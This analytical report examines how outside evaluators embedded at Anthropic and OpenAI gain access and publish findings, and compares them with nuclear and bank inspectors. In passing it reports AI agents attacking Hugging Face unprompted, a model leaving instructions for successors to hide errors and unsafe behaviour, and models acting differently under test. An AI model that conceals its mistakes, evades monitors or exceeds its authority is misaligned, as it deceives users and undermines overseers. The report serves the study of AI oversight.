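On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" to Anthropic. He wanted the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, he wrote, mainly because companies were using AI to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan because a promise to slow down is hard to check from outside. A company could announce that it was holding back one model while quietly training the next, and only people who could see its training systems would know.

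Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Regulators keep some of their examiners in their own offices, but bank examiners have a legal right to examine the bank wherever they work. Anthropic, by contrast, was volunteering, and Amodei asked governments to make other developers accept the same arrangement. Shorter visits came before this, including one in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

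### Bargaining over who controls the report

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, quotes two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing measures such as having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A company observer would have much the same effect as the escorts who used to accompany the NRC's visiting inspectors, since employees may say less when a colleague is listening.

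Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the company they assess. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

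Anthropic told Reuters that "significant control" did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had already moved on by 8 October.

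### The terms of 15 October

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that METR's team had started work. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

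The six METR employees have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It withholds customer data, legally privileged exchanges with its lawyers, and the architecture of its models. The fullest account of these terms is *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, published by the French technology site Clubic.

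Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that METR signed an agreement with OpenAI a month later. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. An evaluator who thinks a model's design makes it dangerous must therefore persuade the company to let her examine the design. OCC examiners also need permission to see some records, but they get it from their own agency.

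METR can publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contain. These terms are clearly better than those for METR's shorter evaluations. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days of remote access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR told Reuters that its report under the new arrangement would describe the scope of its work, its access and other limitations.

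The embedded team is bound by agreements and does not share its work with the rest of METR, including researchers on other projects with Anthropic. This protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the six to check their judgement with colleagues who know other AI companies. Fiechter's team made a similar criticism of OCC examiners who rarely saw a second bank.

### Three levels of access

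Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators.

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can publish | Who was there in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | What Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Its own findings, with redactions it can publicly challenge | Nobody named |
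| Third | Roughly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and was reviewing the August 2026 report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

Accenture's position is less clear. On 18 September, four weeks before announcing its partnership with METR, Anthropic said that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would be its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The announcement describes embedded evaluators as people who can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to employees. But in October METR was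 the only evaluator at the third level, and Anthropic described its other partnerships as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic approves reports by new evaluators, so Faculty's first reports will probably need its approval.

Anthropic presents the lower levels as a trial period in which it can check that evaluators keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. This precaution is sensible because a leak could help a rival or a criminal. But Anthropic also decides who moves up, which gives evaluators who want more access a reason not to annoy it. A bank, by contrast, cannot reduce its examiners' access in response to a critical letter.

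### Who pays, and who knows whom

Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture for the first phase of the work, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

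Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its model Claude, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. The signatories of the open letter would presumably count that as significant other business. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that Accenture, its parent company, helps clients install. Accenture has many other sources of income and a reputation to protect, so it may report such a finding anyway. But Short and colleagues found that factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and Anthropic is in the supplier's position.

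Anthropic accepts part of the criticism. It says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that government money or a pooled fund would be better in the long run. Neither existed when it made the announcement, so its options were to pay Accenture, find evaluators with other sources of money, or wait.

METR shows that the second option can work, at least for a nonprofit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, METR takes no money from AI companies and relies on donations and support from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. It does accept free use of the companies' models. In August it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

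David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others consider METR too close to Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The NRC took a similar view of friendships when it kept resident inspectors away from plant social events. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, which remains true under the October terms.

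Access can make an evaluator cautious even if no money changes hands. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In their report on the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An examiner at Goldman had a similar worry after the Santander deal, but the New York Fed could rely on the bank's legal duty to answer, whereas METR has only its agreement with the company.

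### Six people

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He welcomed the access but expected the evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports while also trying to design their own tests. He thought the comparison with banks was unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have bigger teams, rotating staff and decades of examination behind them. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

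Krell is right about the banks, since the New York Fed alone had over three times as many people assigned to each of its largest firms in 2014. Nuclear residents often work in pairs, but they have visiting specialists and a written inspection programme to rely on. The embedded team has neither, and Anthropic admits that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

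A separate METR investigation of how fast Anthropic was improving its models covered only that subject and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. At that rate, six people could run two such investigations at once, which would be enough for a serious look at a few questions each quarter but not for checking all of Anthropic's safety commitments.

### What redaction did to METR's November review

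METR published the results of that investigation on 5 November, but the embedded team did not produce them. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the review had begun well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. The terms also differed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The review is still the best available example of what readers get when an evaluator sees a great deal and the company decides how much of it to publish.

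According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

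The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

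METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken them some other way. Checking the 80% estimate would require seeing the rest of the evidence.

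METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outside experts, who can't see this evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

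McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is strong, since METR's readers worry about AI development moving too fast. But it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which reason led to a particular one. Anthropic could also use the second reason to justify withholding almost any detailed evidence on this subject.

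Deep access still let METR tell the public something it would not otherwise have known. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

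METR also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will contradict a company it depends on for access. METR could not make Anthropic act on its view, though McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy.

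Heavy redaction makes the dispute over independence more important. When a report includes its evidence, readers can check the reasoning even if they distrust the evaluator. In November they could not check most of the reasoning, so their confidence in the 80% figure depended largely on their trust in METR. A similar report by Faculty, which Anthropic pays, would be harder to believe.

The embedded team's reports should be less heavily redacted, since Anthropic has promised to redact only narrow categories of information. Tom's Hardware gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. If there are no broader categories, much of the evidence missing in November might have been published, because it concerned what was speeding up research. If Anthropic can also redact anything that might help a rival, the next report could be redacted about as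 heavily.

In late November 2026, METR's list of updates still contained no report from the embedded team. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest research, came out on 20 November and used tests of public models, which METR could have run without embedding staff at Anthropic.

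## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same for his company that day. OpenAI had particular reason to reassure people because its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. Ten days after Altman's pledge, the company published the conditions it wanted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they covered four areas for testing and seven principles, including time for OpenAI to fix problems before assessors publish them.

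OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as assessors. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they were Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the assessments would also help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. OpenAI was under pressure at the time because California had just sued it, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

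### What each assessor will examine

| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to undermine their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | The public, in two reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | None given | The public, after redactions |
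| Transluce | Do OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks | The public, after redactions, and a board committee in full |
| Goodfire | What do a model's inner workings reveal during training? | The internals of models in training | None given | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo has the broadest question. Its team of six will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). There is some reason to worry about this. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour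 from the user.

OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to test: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three.

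These claims depend on one another. Earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them, so a model that passes every test might still misbehave in ordinary use. Records of ordinary use help check for this, but a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors cannot detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo therefore has to establish how good the monitors are before anyone can rely much on its finding about internal use.

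For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, some of them unreleased, and checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through training. Apollo will also get training data, test results, records of attempts to correct a model's behaviour, and the cases that monitors flagged. It can see the rewards models received in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, alongside the reasoning the models wrote down. That should help it judge whether a reward taught a model to cheat. But the access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and Apollo can't search beyond them for unexpected problems.

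Staffing is probably not Apollo's main problem. If all six work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks over the four months, nearly four times the effort METR put into its review of Anthropic's pace of development.

METR's work is narrower, though METR has more freedom within it. Thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR can decide what to search for and which experiments to run, within that run and the agreed access. Starting with the largest run is sensible because new kinds of misbehaviour may well appear first in the most heavily trained models, but a clean result would cover only that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed that METR will assess its monitoring systems, which METR had recently stress-tested.

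OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the alignment assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR had said in October that assessors doing such work should ideally have access to code, including training code, and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

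Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that from early December, Transluce staff will review the evaluations OpenAI runs after the main stage of training to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task to score well without doing it). They can also run some of their own tests on the same models and compare what each set of tests catches. They can read the models' raw reasoning, and at least one of the models is for internal use only. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce says it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

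Goodfire's role looks more like consulting. Its researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The blog thezvi compared this to contract work and passed on a report that Goodfire had declined a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a firm that OpenAI reportedly considered buying, and that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, is an odd choice for informing the public. Its work may still prevent more harm than that of the others, since the people who read its findings can change the training.

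Even with good access, assessors may struggle with the volume of material. Three researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The company gave them two days on site, then invited them back for four more. They had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Transluce has six weeks, but it will also receive a large number of transcripts.

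### What the assessors can publish

Three press accounts of the publication rules seem to conflict, but they can all be right because OpenAI has separate powers to limit what Apollo sees and what it publishes. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. UA.News reports that Apollo can publish independent conclusions but that OpenAI can limit the evidence for them. Mother Jones emphasises OpenAI's right to withhold information from Apollo altogether.

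OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it might look bad.

A similar rule applies to the reports. Under the terms Apollo published, OpenAI can ask for cuts to confidential material, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a cut merely because it dislikes a finding. If Apollo found that a reward had taught a model to hide its mistakes, OpenAI could ask it to cut the description of the reward, and perhaps the data showing its effect, but not the conclusion that training had encouraged concealment. Apollo could then explain how the cuts affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Readers would still have to take much of the reasoning on trust, as with METR's November review of Anthropic.

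The ban on cutting unfavourable findings is hard to enforce because damaging evidence will often also be confidential. OpenAI would then have a legitimate reason to ask for its removal, and Apollo could hardly prove that the company had another motive.

Transluce accepted tighter limits on publication. It has editorial control, but OpenAI receives the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so OpenAI could ask to redact most of the evidence. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if the worst deception turns up in one of them.

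The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes the committee as independent. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's executives. This is an advantage, because board members will know what the public does not. But the committee is part of OpenAI's structure, so Transluce has no agreed way to take a problem to an outside authority.

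### When an employee is the source

Apollo also cannot publish information based on its conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. If OpenAI confirms this, Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it but Apollo finds a week-long gap in the monitoring records, Apollo can publish what the records show, subject to redaction. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no access to the records, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but probably not that it was a week of monitoring.

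Such a rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken, especially about systems they do not run, and a company should have a chance to correct them before an error appears in print. Apollo's right to publicise a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often. But Apollo can get an attestation only by telling OpenAI what it has heard. If few employees are allowed to speak to Apollo, the company may be able to guess who said it.

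### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Boise State Public Radio. The former employees later said they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

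Both explanations could be true. Evaluators are there to receive sensitive information, so an employee who helps them more than a company wants may also break its confidentiality rules. Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had authorised it. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings exposed the dangers of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he was likely to side with the employees. Even so, the dismissals may well deter their colleagues, whatever the reason for them.

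An embedded evaluator needs to talk with people who can speak freely, because documents mostly help her with questions she already knows to ask. If she does not know that a team keeps a separate log of strange behaviour, she will not request it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Resident inspectors and bank examiners rely on such conversations too. The New York Fed's practice of asking several managers the same question would work less well if the bank chose who answered.

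At OpenAI, Apollo may speak to employees the company has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't report a concern about her manager to Apollo without OpenAI learning that she is talking to them. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. That helps when Apollo knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to come forward confidentially.

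Nobody has measured how much the dismissals have discouraged staff. The dismissals must have made the approved list more important, since employees on it at least know they have permission.

### Scoped access and Altman's promise

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Von Arx said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She asked people to imagine an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has a personal dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support his point about access.

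Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, objected more broadly that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide much of what assessors examine or set different terms for each. Some differences make sense, since an assessor studying one training run does not need the same records as one reviewing a set of tests. But others have no obvious technical reason. For instance, Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models, while Apollo's announced terms cover unreleased models and contain no such ban.

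GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* offers a more neutral standard. The paper was published in September, before OpenAI announced its terms. It recommends that companies start embedding assessors now, that assessments be continuous, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Apollo's two reports in four months would meet the quarterly target while the pilot lasts, but Transluce's assessment is a single six-week visit. GovAI also wants assessors to cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment. OpenAI's four assessments deal mainly with alignment and monitoring. None appears to focus on agents' permissions, a notable omission after agents had broken into another company's systems.

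OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that mattered most for checking its safety claims. In practice, the company starts with a claim and supplies the evidence it thinks assessors need to test it. Assessors can get a definite answer to a narrow question in a few months, while a small team with free access to the whole company might spend that long learning its systems.

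Phasing in access also guards against leaks, which is one reason Anthropic gives new evaluators less access at first. But Anthropic gave METR employee-level access within about five weeks of its promise, while OpenAI has not given it to any outside assessor. OpenAI has also said little publicly about what would earn an assessor more access, or when. Its clearest commitment is to Transluce. They plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Thezvi welcomed the pilots because OpenAI hosted them voluntarily, but noted that the company's announcement mentioned the White House Accord and not Altman's pledge.

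Because Apollo starts from OpenAI's claims, it can refute those it is asked to test but may miss dangers they don't cover. Its access may also be too limited to answer even the agreed questions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. These may be the limits Apollo disclosed in November rather than new ones. Either way, if Apollo finds no subversion, readers will need to know how much it could check, so its right to describe its limits matters.

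## Nuclear plants, banks and AI companies compared

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI differ from each other and from those at nuclear plants and banks. The table compares them as of early December 2026.

| | NRC | Bank regulators | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal regulation | Federal statute | An agreement the company can end | Agreements for limited pilots |
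| Who employs and pays the inspectors | The NRC | The regulators, some of them funded by fees from banks | METR, from donations and public bodies; Anthropic pays Accenture | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire; METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Number on site | At least two residents per plant, plus visitors | Dozens assigned to each of the largest banks, not all on site | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, plus staff from the other three |
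| Time limit | Seven years at one plant | Five years for the OCC's lead examiners, three to five at the New York Fed | None published | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Material withheld | Very little, since residents have employees' access | Very little, though examiners need their own agency's approval for some records | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and material that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
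| Standard they judge against | Licence limits, regulations and a scale of risk | Laws, guidance and ratings from 1 to 5 | Anthropic's own policies and METR's judgement | Four claims for Apollo, other questions for the rest |
| Escalation route | Regional managers, then headquarters | Team leader, then review by senior officials | Anthropic's managers, then the public | OpenAI's managers, then the public; a board committee for Transluce |
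| Publication | Reports every quarter | Findings confidential, formal orders usually public | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | Mostly public after redactions; Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| Power to stop an activity | The NRC can order a shutdown | Regulators can restrict or close a bank | None | None |

Resident inspectors and bank examiners report to agencies that can shut down a reactor or close a bank, though they can't do so themselves, and the firms know this. METR's team at Anthropic has access close to a resident inspector's, but nobody it reports to can give Anthropic an order.

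### Inspectors per thousand employees

Relative to the number of employees, six embedded evaluators at a company that trains some of the world's most capable models are probably a larger presence than the examiners at a very large bank. The headcounts below are round assumptions, not published figures, so the ratios are only rough.

| Site | Inspectors | Assumed employees | Inspectors per thousand employees |
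|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant with two reactors | 2 | 700 | 2.9 |
| Very large bank | 53 to 100 | 300,000 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 6 | 5,000 | 1.2 |

The lower figure for the bank is the sum of the OCC's average of 33 examiners per large company in 2013 and the about 20 people the New York Fed had for each of its largest firms in 2014. The higher figure is roughly the total that Fiechter's team reported at some US banks. If the lobby group is right that the biggest banks have hundreds of examiners, 300 examiners would raise the bank's ratio to 1.0, close to Anthropic's.

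The order of the three doesn't depend much on the guess about Anthropic's headcount. With 3,000 employees its ratio would be 2.0, and with 10,000 it would be 0.6. The ratio would exceed the plant's only if Anthropic had fewer than about 2,100 employees, and would fall below the bank's higher figure only if it had more than 18,000.

The ratio is a poor measure of the quality of oversight. Most of a bank's employees work in branches, call centres and back offices that examiners rarely need to visit, so the bank's ratio understates how closely examiners watch its riskiest business. The plant's ratio leaves out visiting specialists, and METR's team has no equivalent.

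AI systems also do part of Anthropic's work but don't appear in its headcount. Staff using its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true of all 5,000 employees, they would do the work of 60,000, and the ratio would fall to 0.1, lower than the bank's. The estimate is probably much too high, and evaluators use AI as well, but the amount of work to check can grow much faster than headcount.

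A high ratio is also no guarantee. Davis-Besse had two residents for one reactor and they still missed the hole in its lid.

### A skipped safety test

Suppose a team is behind schedule and goes ahead without a safety test due that week. The manager intends to run it next month. Nobody is hurt, and the team has told nobody else.

At a nuclear plant, the missed test might be for a backup pump. The plant's operating limits set how often the crew must test such equipment, so missing the date is a problem even if the pump works. A resident has several chances to notice, since she reads the control room log, hears the day's plan at the morning meeting and may have wanted to watch that test. When she raises it, the crew runs the test, probably within a day or so. If the pump passes, the NRC's calculation shows almost no added risk, the lapse is either a green finding or too minor to record, and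 the case goes no further. The calculation measures the danger from the pump and largely leaves out why the crew skipped the test, so a plant where managers regularly put the schedule first could look much like one that made a single mistake. If someone had signed the test off as complete, the resident might never find out, as happened with the cleaning of the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

At a bank, the missed test might be an independent check of a new model for measuring trading losses. Examiners are unlikely to see the bank skip it. They would probably learn of it from the bank's internal auditors, or from a routine report if they noticed that something was missing, which the OCC's team at JPMorgan did not. They can then demand every document about the decision and issue a finding called a matter requiring attention. The case stalls before any stronger measure, because the bank may take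 a year or more to complete its repairs and an order needs approval from several offices. Under the OCC and FDIC's October 2025 proposal, examiners might not be able to issue the finding unless they could show that skipping the check broke a rule or could do the bank material financial harm.

Anthropic might start using a new model internally before testing whether it would sabotage its users' work. METR's evaluators would have a good chance of hearing about this, because Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as colleagues. But they would first have to decide whether the test was compulsory. No regulation requires it, so that depends on Anthropic's own policy, which Anthropic can change. If managers disagreed with METR or were slow to respond, METR could publish its view without their approval, but it could not make them run the test or stop using the model in the meantime. The prospect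 of a public report might still be enough to get the test done.

At OpenAI the same lapse would more likely go unnoticed. Apollo can look only at agreed models, periods and claims, so it would notice the lapse only if the test fell within them. Transluce reviews the tests that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training and could spot a gap, but only for a handful of models during its six weeks. If the model were for internal use only, Transluce could not publish what it found, though it could take the matter to the board committee. The rules would not let an employee tell Apollo without OpenAI knowing about the conversation.

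The NRC is best at getting the test done, and METR may be best at telling the public why it was skipped. None of the four deals well with the deadline, which would remain for the next test.

### The case against the comparison

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) rejects Amodei's banking precedent. He argues that bank supervisors are inside banks only because the government requires it, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He thinks embedded evaluators will end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in scandal.

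Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who works there with the same skills and the same data for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for a job at the company. If evaluators were paid as much as the staff, he argues, the money would have to come from people who had invested in Anthropic. But bank examiners could also earn far more at the firms they supervise, and the job moves that Lucca and colleagues traced don't suggest that they generally trade leniency for jobs. The two cases differ partly because AI evaluation teams are smaller. An agency with hundreds of examiners can manage if several leave for the banks each year, while METR's team would lose a third of its staff if two people left.

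Karpf is right about the legal force, but his claim that monitoring fails without it is too sweeping. The Fed had all the powers it needed at SVB and was still drafting an agreement when the bank failed. METR, which has no power over Anthropic, has publicly contradicted the company on whether its models had reached a warning threshold. The main weakness is that Anthropic can end or weaken the arrangement without throwing anyone out, by declining to renew an agreement or sharing things more slowly.

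Evaluators also have few agreed standards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, says that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. As systems act more independently and work with one another, she says, more things can vary and the results become less reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure a test result holds outside the test setting.

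A resident inspector can check a pump against the plant's licence, but an evaluator who finds that a model deceived its testers in 2% of trials has no rule for deciding whether that is acceptable. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, say it remains unclear what makes an evaluation good or what evaluators should evaluate. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), notes that companies, private evaluators, government agencies and academics also follow different disclosure norms, and tries to set out principles that would suit all of them.

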